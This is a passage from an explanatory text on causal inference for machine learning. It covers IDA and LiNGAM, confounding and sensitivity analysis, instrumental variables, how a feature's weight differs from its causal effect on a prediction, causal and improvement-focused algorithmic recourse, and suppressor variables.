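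The second step only requires looking at X's immediate neighbours. Maathuis and colleagues prove that if a set of parents creates no new collider at X, at least one graph in the class gives X exactly those parents. This makes the method fast enough for thousands of variables. Their version that listed every equivalent graph could not reliably handle 15 variables, while the local version took about three seconds with 99 possible causes. However, the local version does not count how many graphs produce each value. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) gives an example in which six graphs have an effect of 1 and one graph has an effect of −1. The full list suggests a positive effect, but the local version shows only that both values are possible.

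We can also apply IDA to the four-variable model. The arrows into Y are the same in every equivalent graph, but the lines X2 – X1 and X2 – X3 can point in three combinations. (They can't both point to X2, which would make it a new collider.) With unlimited data, IDA would report these values:

| | Possible effects on Y | Lower bound | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −1 or −0.04 | 0.04 | −1 |
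| X2 | 0.4 or 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X3 | −1 or −0.04 | 0.04 | −1 |

Every bound is correct, but ranking the variables by their bounds puts X2 first, even though it has the smallest effect. A large bound is evidence of a large effect, but a variable with a large effect may still have a small bound because the data don't determine the direction of an arrow.

With limited data, the estimated graph may be wrong. The correlation between X1 and Y is only −0.03, which a test at the 5% level with 1,000 observations would miss in about 85% of samples. In those samples, the PC algorithm would delete the line between X1 and Y, even though the structural coefficient is −1. Maathuis and Nandy warn that the standard errors from IDA's regressions understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the estimated graph were correct.

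### Tests against real interventions

For the riboflavin problem, Maathuis and colleagues had 71 samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. IDA gave a single possible effect for 77.5% of the genes and never more than five for any gene. They repeated the analysis on ten resampled data sets and ranked the genes by the median lower bound. Only one gene was in the top ten of both this ranking and a ranking by lasso weights. The choice of method therefore matters, but nobody had yet knocked down the genes to check which ranking is better.

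Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010) ran that check on yeast. In *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, they used measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 unmodified yeast cultures to predict the effects of deleting a gene. They compared the predictions with measurements from 234 strains, each missing one gene, and defined the largest 10% of the measured effects as the targets. The table shows how many of each method's top 50 predictions were targets. Elastic net is a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties.

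| Method | Targets among the top 50 predictions |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic net | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5 |

The lasso and elastic net weights were only slightly better than chance at finding the strongest effects, as expected of methods built for prediction. On simulated data from five ten-gene networks, IDA did substantially better than both regressions in three networks and about equally well in the other two.

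Stekhoven and colleagues then tested IDA with new experiments on the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They ran IDA on 100 random halves of a data set with 47 samples and 21,326 genes, and ranked the genes by how consistently they seemed to affect flowering time. The top 25 included five genes already known to affect it. They could test nine of the other 20 by growing plants without the gene, and for four of the nine, flowering time changed significantly in at least one of three measurements. If none of the nine had an effect, we would expect about one to show such a change by chance.

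The yeast result may not generalise, because the PC algorithm's output can depend on the order of the genes in the data file, which should make no difference. Maathuis and Nandy describe a test in which researchers shuffled the order and reran the algorithm on the same data. Each run found about 5,000 connections, but only about 2,000 of them appeared in nearly every run. A later version of the algorithm removes this dependence.

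*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) adds that the 2010 result is sensitive to what counts as a correct prediction. Its test was larger, with 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 gene deletions, and much stricter. An effect counted only if both the deleted gene and the responding gene moved outside the range of all other measurements, as happened for about 0.1% of gene pairs. The paper compared the PC algorithm, the lasso and several other methods with a new one that uses experimental data. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) reports that only the new method could be distinguished from random guessing. The test did not directly repeat the 2010 one, because it used the PC algorithm to rank arrows, not to bound total effects. Still, the evidence for IDA's large lead over the lasso comes mainly from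 one data set and one definition of success.

### Using non-normal errors to find directions

If the errors are not normal, we can infer the direction of an arrow from the data, because only the regression in the causal direction leaves a residual that is independent of the predictor. In an earlier example, X was +1 or −1 with equal chances and Y was X plus a standard normal error. If we regress Y on X, the residual is that error, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 1/2, and the residual X − Y/2 is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. Its average given Y is tanh(Y) − Y/2, which is about 0.26 when Y is 1 and −0.50 when Y is 3.

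LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) extends this idea to many variables. The solution of a linear structural model is X = (I − B)⁻¹ε, so every variable is a mixture of independent errors. Independent component analysis can recover the mixing matrix if at most one of the errors is normal. Inverting that matrix, then reordering and scaling the rows, gives the structural coefficients. The algorithm then orders the variables so that none depends on a later one. Sampling error means that no order fits exactly, so the algorithm sets some small coefficients to zero. A newer version, DirectLiNGAM, repeatedly finds a variable that none of the others cause and removes its influence from the rest.

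LiNGAM returns one graph instead of a class, so we can then apply the parents rule, which doesn't need normal errors. LiNGAM doesn't need faithfulness, so effects that cancel don't lead to a wrong graph. However, the equations must be linear, the graph must have no cycles, and the errors must be independent, which excludes hidden common causes. If the errors are close to normal, the evidence of causal direction is weak, so the method needs a great deal of data.

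These assumptions are hard to check, and recent tests suggest that a method's success in one setting is a poor guide to its success in another. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods including PC, LiNGAM and neural networks pretrained on simulated data. The tests used 1,000 artificial models, 100 models of everyday processes, 100 models based on scientific formulas, and some real data sets with published graphs. No method was best throughout, and good results on the artificial models did not reliably carry over to the others. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) tested LiNGAM and PC on a small simulation of brain images. Both found the one true connection, but two-thirds of the connections LiNGAM reported and 91% of those PC reported were false.

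In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested what makes methods for inferring gene networks fail. They simulated 25 genes in 800 cells with a linear model and added one problem at a time. On clean data, the best causal methods recovered the connections almost perfectly. When the simulation replaced most readings with zeros, as happens when instruments fail to detect a gene, simple correlation beat every causal method. Adding hidden common causes made all the methods worse and left little difference between them.

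### Unmeasured common causes

Maathuis and colleagues show how hidden variables can mislead IDA. Suppose a hidden variable L1 affects X and Y, another hidden variable L2 affects Z and Y, and neither X nor Z affects Y. X and Z are uncorrelated, but both are correlated with Y. Without hidden variables, the only graph that fits this pattern is X → Y ← Z, so IDA reports a definite effect of each variable on Y, although both effects are zero. A variant of the PC algorithm called FCI allows for hidden variables, but it leaves more directions undecided.

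Even if we know the graph, we can't adjust for a variable that we haven't measured. We can, however, work out how much its absence changes the coefficient. Suppose that a regression with the right controls would be

Y = θ·X + γ·U + cᵀZ + e

where θ is the total effect of X, but U is unmeasured, so we regress Y on X and Z only. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient on X is Cov(x̃, Y)/Var(x̃), where x̃ is the residual of X after a regression on Z. Substituting the equation for Y, and dropping the terms that are uncorrelated with x̃, gives

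coefficient = θ + γ·Cov(x̃, U)/Var(x̃) = θ + γ·δ

Here δ is the coefficient on X in a regression of U on X and Z, or the difference in U between cases that are one unit apart in X but have the same Z. The omitted-variable bias is δ times the coefficient on U in the full regression. Without controls, this is the earlier formula for smoking and birth weight. In the four-variable model, leaving out X2 gives X1 a coefficient of −1 + 1.2·0.8 = −0.04, as before.

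An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, simulates hourly wages. A degree raises the wage by 2, and each unit of ability raises it by 5. Experience and the parents' wage also affect it. People with more ability are more likely to get a degree. A linear model with all four features recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variance in new data. When ability is left out, the model still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient on the degree rises to about 3.

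The formula explains the increase. Graduates have about 0.19 more units of ability than non-graduates whose parents earn the same, and 5·0.19 is about 1. Leaving ability out hardly changes the accuracy of wage predictions, because most of the variation in wages comes from the parents' wage and the degree partly stands in for ability. But a government that used this model to decide whether to fund more degrees would overestimate the gain by half.

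### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The bias formula contains two numbers that we don't know, but we can ask how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, make the question easier to answer by replacing the two numbers with shares of variance, which have no units:

|bias| = √(R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X)) · √(Var(ê) / Var(x̃))

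The hidden variable explains a share R²_X of the variation in X that remains after adjusting for the measured controls, and a share R²_Y of the variation in Y that remains after adjusting for X and those controls. The last factor comes from the regression we have already run, where ê is the residual of Y.

In the wage example, ability explains about 40% of the remaining variation in degrees and 25% of the remaining variation in wages. The last factor is about 2.4, so the bias is √(0.25·0.40/0.60)·2.4, or about 1, as before.

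In practice we don't know these shares, so Cinelli and Hazlett suggest reporting a robustness value. This is the share r that a hidden variable would have to explain of both X and Y to reduce the estimate to zero. It satisfies

r² / (1 − r) = β²·Var(x̃) / Var(ê)

where β is the estimated coefficient. For the wage model without ability, the right-hand side is about 1.6 and r is 69%. Ability explains much less than this, so it can't account for the whole estimate, and indeed the true effect is 2 and not zero.

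An analyst with real data has to judge whether a hidden variable of that strength is plausible. One way is to compare it with a measured control and ask, for example, whether ability could explain three times as much as the parents' wage does. The comparison is only as good as the analyst's reasons for thinking the hidden variable resembles the measured one.

### Confounders measured with error

Often we can measure a confounder only roughly, and adjusting for the rough measurement removes only part of the confounding. Suppose that in the four-variable model we observe X2 plus independent noise, and that noise makes up 20% of the variance of the measurement. If we regress Y on X1 and this measurement, the coefficient on X1 is −0.61 instead of −1. If noise makes up half the variance, the coefficient is −0.29. If the measurement were pure noise, the coefficient would be −0.04, the same as without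 adjustment. A larger sample does not remove this bias, and we cannot detect it from the regression output.

Noise in X itself pulls the coefficient towards zero, and adjustment makes this worse. Suppose we measure X2 exactly, but noise makes up 20% of the variance in our measurement of X1. Without controls, this noise would shrink X1's coefficient by 20%. Adjusting for X2 removes most of the real variation in X1 but none of the noise. The real part of the residual has variance 0.36 and the noise has variance 0.25, so the coefficient is −0.36/0.61 = −0.59. Independent noise in Y makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

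According to the scikit-learn page, tests of ability, such as IQ tests, may partly measure education, which would make the score a bad control.

### Instruments and experiments

An instrument is a variable that affects X, affects Y only through X, and shares no causes with Y. Suppose a lottery awards scholarships. Winning makes people 10 percentage points more likely to get a degree, and winners earn 0.2 more per hour on average. If the scholarship affects wages only through the degree, the effect of a degree must be 0.2/0.1 = 2. In general, we can write Y = θ·X + R, where R contains everything else that affects Y, including hidden confounders. An instrument Z is uncorrelated with R, so Cov(Z, Y) = θ·Cov(Z, X) and

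θ = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

We don't need to measure ability. This is also the right way to use a variable that affects Y only through X. Adding that variable to the regression as a control makes the bias from hidden confounding worse.

Because the lottery changes few people's education, the instrumental-variable estimate has a standard error about ten times that of an ordinary regression on the same people. The estimate is also sensitive to small violations of the assumption that winning affects wages only through education. If winning also raised wages by 0.05 in some other way, such as by reducing debt, the estimate would be 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. And if a degree helps some people more than others, the estimate is the average effect only for those whose decision depended on the scholarship.

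An experiment that sets X at random removes these difficulties, because X then has no parents. In a hypothetical example from Maathuis and Nandy, 20% of prisoners who take part in a programme are later rearrested, compared with 50% of those who don't. If the prisoners volunteered, the participants may simply have been more motivated. If researchers chose the participants by rolling a die, the programme caused the difference, and we can expect a rearrest rate of about 20% if every prisoner takes part.

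Experiments on some variables can also help to identify the causes of another. This is how the successful method in the larger yeast test works. Meinshausen and colleagues give an example in which C causes Y and Y causes D:

- Y = C + error
- D = 2·Y + error

In one setting, C and all the errors have variance 1. In the other, an intervention raises the variance of C and of D's error to 4. Regressing Y on C alone gives a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both settings. Adding D improves the predictions, but the coefficients on C and D change from 0.2 and 0.4 in the first setting to 0.5 and 0.25 in the second. The method tries many sets of variables, keeps those for which neither the coefficients nor the residual variance changes detectably between settings, and reports the variables common to all of them. No intervention may act directly on Y, but the researchers don't need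 to know which variables the interventions changed.

On the yeast data, the method's first four predictions were all strong effects by the strict definition, as were seven of its first 20. Among 25 gene pairs picked at random, the expected number of strong effects is 0.03.

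## How does a feature's weight relate to its causal effect on the prediction?

A predictive model's output is itself a variable, distinct from the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender's model computes a predicted repayment Ŷ from the features in an application, while Y is what the applicant later repays. Changing a feature can change Ŷ and Y by different amounts, or change only one of them.

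Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, give the example of a classifier that labels patients as healthy or sick from the dose of a medicine, their blood pressure and their heart rate. If the dose has a large weight, a doctor might raise the dose to move a patient into the healthy class. But a higher dose may also raise blood pressure and heart rate, which are inputs to the model too, so it could worsen both the prediction and the patient's health.

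### The prediction as a node in the graph

Blöbaum and Shimizu deal with this by adding Ŷ to the causal graph. A linear model computes

Ŷ = w₀ + w₁·X₁ + w₂·X₂ + …

A linear model's formula for its prediction Ŷ has the form of a structural equation without an error term. In the causal graph, Ŷ is a new node whose parents are the model's inputs, and the weights are the structural coefficients on the arrows from those inputs. The arrows into Ŷ may differ from the arrows into the actual outcome Y. For example, a disease causes a symptom, but the symptom causes the model's diagnosis.

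The weight is therefore the feature's direct effect on Ŷ, or how much the prediction changes if we change this input and hold the other inputs fixed. Anyone can make such a change by editing one number in the file that the model reads. If we change the feature in the world instead, other features may respond. By the path rule,

effect of X on Ŷ = Σ wⱼ·(total effect of X on Xⱼ)

where the sum covers all the inputs, and the total effect of X on itself is 1. In matrix form, let w be a row of weights with a zero for every variable that isn't an input, including Y. The entries of w(I − B)⁻¹ are then the effects of all the variables on the prediction.

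In the four-variable model with all three features as inputs, X2 has a weight of 2 but an effect of 0.4 on the prediction, because raising it also raises X1 and X3, which have negative weights. In the second version of that model, X2 has a weight of zero but an effect of 1.6 on the prediction. We could delete X2 from the inputs without changing any predictions, and its effect on them would still be 1.6. Blöbaum and Shimizu warn that feature selection can discard important causes in this way.

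### A chain with the target in the middle

All the features in those two models are causes of Y. Many predictive models also use effects of the target, as a diagnostic model does with symptoms. The simplest case is the chain X → Y → Z:

- X = ε_X
- Y = X + ε_Y
- Z = Y + ε_Z

The errors are independent with variance 1. To predict Y from X and Z, we start from X and estimate ε_Y. The difference Z − X equals ε_Y + ε_Z, and the two errors vary equally, so the best linear estimate of ε_Y is half of this difference. Least squares therefore gives

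Ŷ = X + (Z − X)/2 = X/2 + Z/2

The two features have equal weights, but their effects are different.

| | Weight | Effect on Ŷ | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, which raises Z by one unit. Both inputs, X and Z, go up by one unit, so Ŷ rises by the sum of their weights, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Raising Z by one unit doesn't change X or Y, so Ŷ rises only by Z's weight, 0.5.

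The weights become even less informative when Z measures Y precisely. If ε_Z has a variance of 0.01, for example, the weight on Z is 0.99 and the weight on X is 0.01. The effects of X on Ŷ and on Y are both still 1, while Z now has an effect of 0.99 on Ŷ and still has none on Y. Someone who ranked the two features by weight would dismiss X, even though it is the only one that can change Y.

### When do the two effects agree?

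X has the same effect on Ŷ as on Y because of a general rule. If the errors are independent and we fit the weights by least squares with unlimited data and no penalty, then any input whose parents are all inputs too has the same effect on the prediction as on the target.

We can prove this by using the parents rule twice. Let X be such an input.

1. Y is not a parent of X, because Y is not an input. The effect of X on Y is therefore the coefficient on X in the regression of Y on X and pa(X).
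2. Ŷ is an ordinary node in the enlarged graph, with an error of zero. The effect of X on Ŷ is therefore the coefficient on X in the regression of Ŷ on X and pa(X).
3. The difference Y − Ŷ is the residual of the predictive model, so it is uncorrelated with every input. Replacing Y with Ŷ leaves its covariances with X and pa(X) unchanged, and the two regressions give the same coefficients.

In the four-variable model, adding the mediators X1 and X3 as inputs changes the weight on X2. The effect of X2 on the prediction stays at 0.4 whichever mediators we add, because X2 has no parents that could be missing from the inputs.

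If some parents of X are not inputs, the two effects can differ. The error ε_X equals X minus the weighted sum of its parents, and its covariance with any variable is Var(ε_X) times the total effect of X on that variable. Taking the covariance of ε_X with Y − Ŷ gives

effect on Ŷ − effect on Y = Σ b_P·Cov(P, Y − Ŷ) / Var(ε_X)

where the sum covers the parents P of X that are not inputs, and b_P is the structural coefficient of P on X. Suppose we predict Y from X1 and X3 alone in the four-variable model. X2 is then a missing parent of both. The effect of X1 on the prediction is −0.02, the same as its weight, while its effect on Y is −1.

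A child of Y always has a missing parent, since Y can't be an input to its own prediction. If the child's other parents are all inputs, the formula simplifies to

effect on Ŷ = b·Var(Y − Ŷ) / Var(ε_Z)

where b is the structural coefficient of Y on the child Z. In the chain, the residual Y − Ŷ has variance 0.5, which gives 1·0.5/1 = 0.5, as before. The child has no effect on Y, so its effect on the prediction is entirely spurious as a guide to changing Y. It is zero only if b is zero or the model predicts Y perfectly.

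When every variable except Y is an input, as in Blöbaum and Shimizu's usual setting, the only exceptions are the children of Y. More distant effects of Y get a weight of zero. For example, if Z also causes a variable W, then W adds no information about Y once the model has Z. But if we leave out Z and predict Y from X and W, with an error variance of 1 for W, then W's weight and its effect on the prediction are both 1/3, even though W has no effect on Y.

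Blöbaum and Shimizu make the broader claim that the expected values of Ŷ and Y after an intervention differ if the inputs are not exactly the parents of Y. The chain is a counterexample. Its inputs are X and Z, and only X is a parent of Y, but setting X to x makes both expected values equal to x. The weaker claim that the two can differ is correct.

They advise using only the parents of Y as inputs when the aim is to change Y. This works under the same assumptions, because the weights are then Y's own structural coefficients, and each feature's effect on the prediction matches its effect on Y, even for the children of Y. However, the predictions can be less accurate. In the chain, predicting Y from X alone doubles the residual variance from 0.5 to 1.

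A penalty also breaks the agreement. In the earlier ridge regression of Y on X1 and X2, X1's effect on the prediction is −0.64 instead of −1, and X2's is 0.32 instead of 0.4. A model fitted to a small sample will have random errors in its coefficients, and a model that omits a common cause of X and Y is missing a parent of Y.

### Choosing an intervention

Suppose we want to set one feature so that the model predicts a chosen value d. The obvious method is to solve the model's equation for that feature while holding the other inputs at their current or average values:

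x = (d − w₀ − Σ wⱼxⱼ) / w

where w is the feature's own weight and the sum covers the other inputs. In the chain, all the averages are zero. To get a prediction of 3 by changing X, this formula says to set X to 3/0.5 = 6. But Z then rises to 6 on average, and the expected prediction is 6, twice what we wanted.

Blöbaum and Shimizu's algorithm takes these responses into account. It goes through the variables in causal order, so that it reaches each variable after its parents, and it records two numbers for each one:

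- α, the total effect of the chosen feature on this variable
- μ, the variable's expected value if we set the chosen feature to zero

Both follow from the parents' values. α is the sum of the parents' α values, each multiplied by its structural coefficient. μ is the same kind of sum plus the average error. The algorithm then sets the feature to

c = (d − w₀ − Σ wⱼμⱼ) / Σ wⱼαⱼ

The denominator is the feature's effect on the prediction, whereas the obvious method divides by the feature's weight. In the chain, this gives X = 3/1 = 3. The same calculation works for a single patient or applicant if we replace the averages with that person's own values.

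The full procedure first picks the feature with the greatest effect on the prediction, because that feature needs the smallest change. This choice depends on units, and another feature may be easier to change in practice. The algorithm also doesn't limit the value it suggests, so that value may be impossible. Its target is the prediction Ŷ, not the outcome Y. For example, it correctly recommends setting Z to 6 to get a prediction of 3, but this leaves the expected value of Y at zero.

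Blöbaum and Shimizu tested the algorithm on 1,000 random linear models with 70 variables each, 20 of them without parents. In each model they picked one variable as the target and divided the cases into two classes at its median. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds of being in the upper class. They then chose a value for the feature with the greatest effect on the prediction, simulated 1,000 new cases with the feature fixed at that value, and counted how many the classifier put in the upper class. Both methods changed the same feature and differed only in the value chosen.

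With the causal method, setting a higher target for the log odds put more cases in the upper class, and a high enough target could bring the share arbitrarily close to 100%. With the weight-based method, the share stayed at about 68% no matter how high the target was.

The formulas suggest that this ceiling comes from weights with the wrong sign. Raising the desired log odds by one unit changes the log odds that the weight-based method achieves by the ratio of the feature's effect to its weight. If the effect and the weight have opposite signs, aiming higher lowers the achieved log odds. A ceiling of 68% would therefore mean that the weight had the wrong sign in roughly a third of the models. The test measured success by the classifier's own output, so it shows how to change a prediction but not how often the target changed with it.

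Their second example uses records of 392 cars to predict fuel economy in miles per gallon from a car's number of cylinders, weight, engine displacement, horsepower and acceleration. They estimated the causal graph with LiNGAM. The number of cylinders had the greatest effect on the prediction. The algorithm gave eight cylinders for a prediction of 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30, while the formula based on feature weights gave negative or very large numbers of cylinders.

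Blöbaum and Shimizu judged only whether the suggestions made sense given the data and the estimated graph, without building or altering a car. This is a weak test. If the number of cylinders has no parents in the graph, the agreement result implies that the suggested values lie on the ordinary regression line of fuel economy on cylinders, so they would look sensible even if the rest of the graph were wrong. Blöbaum and Shimizu also point out that if the model predicted the number of cylinders instead, changing other features could change the prediction but not the number of cylinders in the engine.

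The Python package lingam includes the method. The LiNGAM Project's tutorial, *Causal Effect on predicted variables*, repeats the car example and recommends 7.871 cylinders to get a prediction of 15. Users can supply a known causal graph or let the package estimate one. According to the LiNGAM Project's *Source code for lingam.causal_effect*, the package ranks features by how far the prediction moves when a feature goes from its mean to one standard deviation above or below it. The ranking depends on how much each feature varies and ignores the direction of the effect. For a non-linear model, the package computes the prediction for a case with average feature values, which can differ from the average prediction.

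The documentation of lingamr, an R version of the software, has an example with six simulated variables in which x3 affects x1 only through x0 and x2. A regression of x1 on all the other variables gives x3 a weight of 0.014, but its total effect on x1 is 21. We can check the agreement result with the regression's weights. One unit of x3 raises x0 by 3 and x2 by 6, and x0 and x2 have weights of 3.24 and 1.97. Adding the contributions of all five inputs gives x3 an effect of 21.0 on the prediction.

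### Changing the score or the outcome

The difference between Ŷ and Y matters most when people act on a model's decisions. Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision after an unfavourable one, such as a refused loan. One common form, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. It assumes people can change each input separately, so for a linear model it relies on the weights. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that advice based on this assumption can be needlessly hard to carry out and involve changing more features than necessary.

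Suppose an applicant in the chain has X = −1 and Z = −1, so the prediction is −1, and the lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 0. If the applicant can change only X, raising it by 1 is enough, because Z will also rise by 1. A calculation from the weights alone holds Z fixed and gives a required rise of 2. Causal recourse methods take such links between features into account and would give the right number.

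However, causal recourse still aims to change Ŷ, so it may tell the applicant to raise Z by 2 if that is easier. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a better decision, from improvement, a better outcome. For example, if a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid, a visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in, but would be just as infectious. ICR puts both Y and Ŷ in the causal graph and recommends the easiest action that is likely enough to improve Y, which restricts the advice to causes of Y.

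They compared the methods on simulated data, assuming correct causal knowledge. In a simulation of job applicants, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only that programmers polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Almost none of these applicants became better qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which took more effort.

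The same paper proves a similar agreement result for yes-or-no outcomes, without assuming linearity. Suppose there are no hidden common causes, the model is optimal, and the new feature values stay within the range of the original data. If people change only causes of Y, their average predicted probability of a good outcome equals the actual probability. The average is over people with the same values of the features that the action doesn't affect. The predictions of a model that relies on symptoms can therefore still reflect real improvement.

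In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyze the linear case when people can change several features at once. The applicant weighs a higher score against the quadratic cost of the changes. If the cost of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others, the best intervention on each feature is proportional to its effect on the prediction divided by its cost, and the weights influence the intervention only through those effects.

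In the chain, if X and Z take equal effort to change, an applicant should push X twice as hard as Z, although their weights are equal. Pushing X by 1 and Z by an extra 0.5 raises the score by 1.25 and Y by 1. If changing Z takes a quarter as much effort, the applicant should push Z by an extra 2 for every unit of X. The score then rises by 2 but Y still rises by 1, so half of the gain in the score is not matched by a gain in Y.

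Avasarala and colleagues applied their method to a simulated loan data set and to records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. In one test, they ruled out direct changes to savings or the credit limit. Both still changed substantially, because applicants changed other features that affected them. A model trained to allow for people's responses predicted better than one that ignored them, and its advantage grew as changes became easier to make. The researchers computed the outcomes with formulas or a fitted model, so the tests do not show how real borrowers would respond.

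### What happens when the lender refits the model?

Raising the predicted score without improving the actual outcome may also stop working. If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, that activity becomes a worse sign of skill, and a model refitted to the new data will give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people who followed recourse advice would still be accepted after such a refit.

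Suppose people in the chain add varying amounts to Z, independently of everything else, with a variance of 2. The difference Z − X now has a variance of 4, and only a quarter of that comes from ε_Y. Refitting the model gives X a weight of 0.75 and Z a weight of 0.25, half its previous weight. If everyone adds the same amount instead, the weights don't change, but the constant falls and cancels the gain. In both cases the effect of X on the prediction is still 1, as the agreement result implies, so applicants who raised X keep the full benefit.

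König and colleagues tested this using a linear causal model fitted to data on first-year college grades. The features were one cause and one effect of the grades. The researchers simulated rejected applicants who followed the advice, then refitted the decision model on data that included these applicants as a third of the sample. The acceptance rate fell by about 80 percentage points for applicants who had followed advice from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but did not change for those who had followed improvement-focused advice.

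The size of the drop depends on the design. The researchers made the effect of the grades easier to change than the cause, so that the first two methods would recommend changing the effect, and they assumed that everyone followed the advice. They also tried five artificial settings. The drop was larger in four of them, at 85 points or more, and between 1 and 16 points in the fifth.

They also prove that, in linear models with independent errors, advice to change only causes of Y still works after the model is refitted, if each person's errors stay the same. This can fail in non-linear models. In one constructed example, the only applicants who get a degree on the model's advice are those with little ability to work independently. The data used for refitting then include many weaker applicants with degrees, so the refitted model rejects people the original would have accepted, even though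 the degree did make them better qualified.

### When the meaningful features are not the inputs

The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and the weight or effect of a single pixel explains very little. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) therefore build a causal graph from the prediction Ŷ and features that people can recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing.

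Sani and colleagues have to infer the arrows into Ŷ from data on the named features and the predictions. They can't read the arrows from the model's weights, as Blöbaum and Shimizu do, because an image classifier has no weight for a feature such as wing shape. The prediction can also be confounded. Ŷ is an exact function of the pixels, but the list of named features is usually incomplete, and a feature missing from the list can affect both Ŷ and a feature on it.

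They use FCI, the variant of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and tell it only that the prediction can't cause the features. It can connect a feature to Ŷ in three ways:

- An ordinary arrow means that the feature affects the prediction.
- A two-headed arrow means that a hidden common cause explains the association, and the feature does not affect the prediction.
- An arrow with a circle at its tail means that the data don't settle which of these is true, and both a causal effect and a hidden common cause may be present.

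To illustrate the method, they generated 5,000 images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. The target depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A neural network trained on the pixels predicted the target with 81% accuracy. They then left circles off the list of features. Rectangles were associated with the predictions, so a regression of the predictions on the remaining features could have given rectangles a sizeable coefficient. FCI instead drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and Ŷ, which correctly indicated a missing feature. It also identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions.

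Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two real data sets, repeating the analysis on many random resamples. For a network that sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, the analysis most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern, out of 26 features, as possible causes of the predictions. For a network that detected pneumonia in 239 chest X-rays, it most consistently identified three findings from radiologists' reports: collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue). These results are plausible, but the researchers say that they have no expertise in birds or lungs and that the true causes of the predictions are unknown. The graphs also don't show how large each effect is.

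A more direct test is to change the feature in an image and run the model again. Sani and colleagues describe a study that tested a commercial skin cancer detector on images of the same lesions with and without violet markings. The markings changed how likely the detector was to classify a lesion as cancerous. In another case, Google's image labelling service labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it. After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

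Such edits work well for a marking or a colour, which can change without altering the rest of the picture. Fluid around a lung changes other parts of an X-ray too, so an edited X-ray would have to include all those changes to show the fluid's full effect on the prediction. Sani and colleagues suggest that image-generating models may make such realistic edits possible, but they did not test their own bird and X-ray results this way.

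## Why can a feature unrelated to the outcome get a large weight?

In the chain X → Y → Z, the feature Z had no effect on the target, but it was at least correlated with it. A feature can also get a large weight when it is statistically independent of the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another channel picks up only the disturbance. If Y is the signal and X2 the disturbance, we can write

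- X2 = ε2
- Y = ε_Y
- X1 = Y + X2

where the two errors are independent and have variance 1. Subtracting X2 from X1 leaves exactly Y, so the best linear prediction is

Ŷ = X1 − X2

The weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although X2 on its own carries no information about Y. X1 alone explains half of the variance of Y, and the two features together explain all of it. Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor, because it lets the model subtract noise from another feature.

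The causal graph is Y → X1 ← X2, with further arrows from X1 and X2 to the prediction Ŷ. X1 is therefore a collider between Y and X2. Among cases where X1 is 3, a case with X2 = 1 must have Y = 2, and a case with X2 = 2 must have Y = 1. Y falls by one for each unit increase in X2, and this slope is X2's weight of −1. The association appears only after we condition on the collider, as with height and education among people who earn the same salary.

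### The suppressor's effect on the prediction

X2 affects the prediction along two paths. The direct path contributes X2's weight, −1. Raising X2 by one unit also raises X1 by one unit, and X1 has a weight of 1, so the path through X1 contributes +1 and the total effect is zero. This agrees with the previous section, which implies that X2's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on Y because X2 has no parents that could be missing from the inputs.

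An analyst might delete X2 from the inputs because it is unrelated to Y. The best prediction from X1 alone is X1/2. Raising X2 by one unit then raises the prediction by 0.5 through X1, whereas it had no net effect when X2 was an input.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure normally rises with age. Suppose that pressure rises by 0.5 units per year of age and by 10 units per unit of disease severity, with every variable measured from its average:

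pressure = 0.5·age + 10·severity

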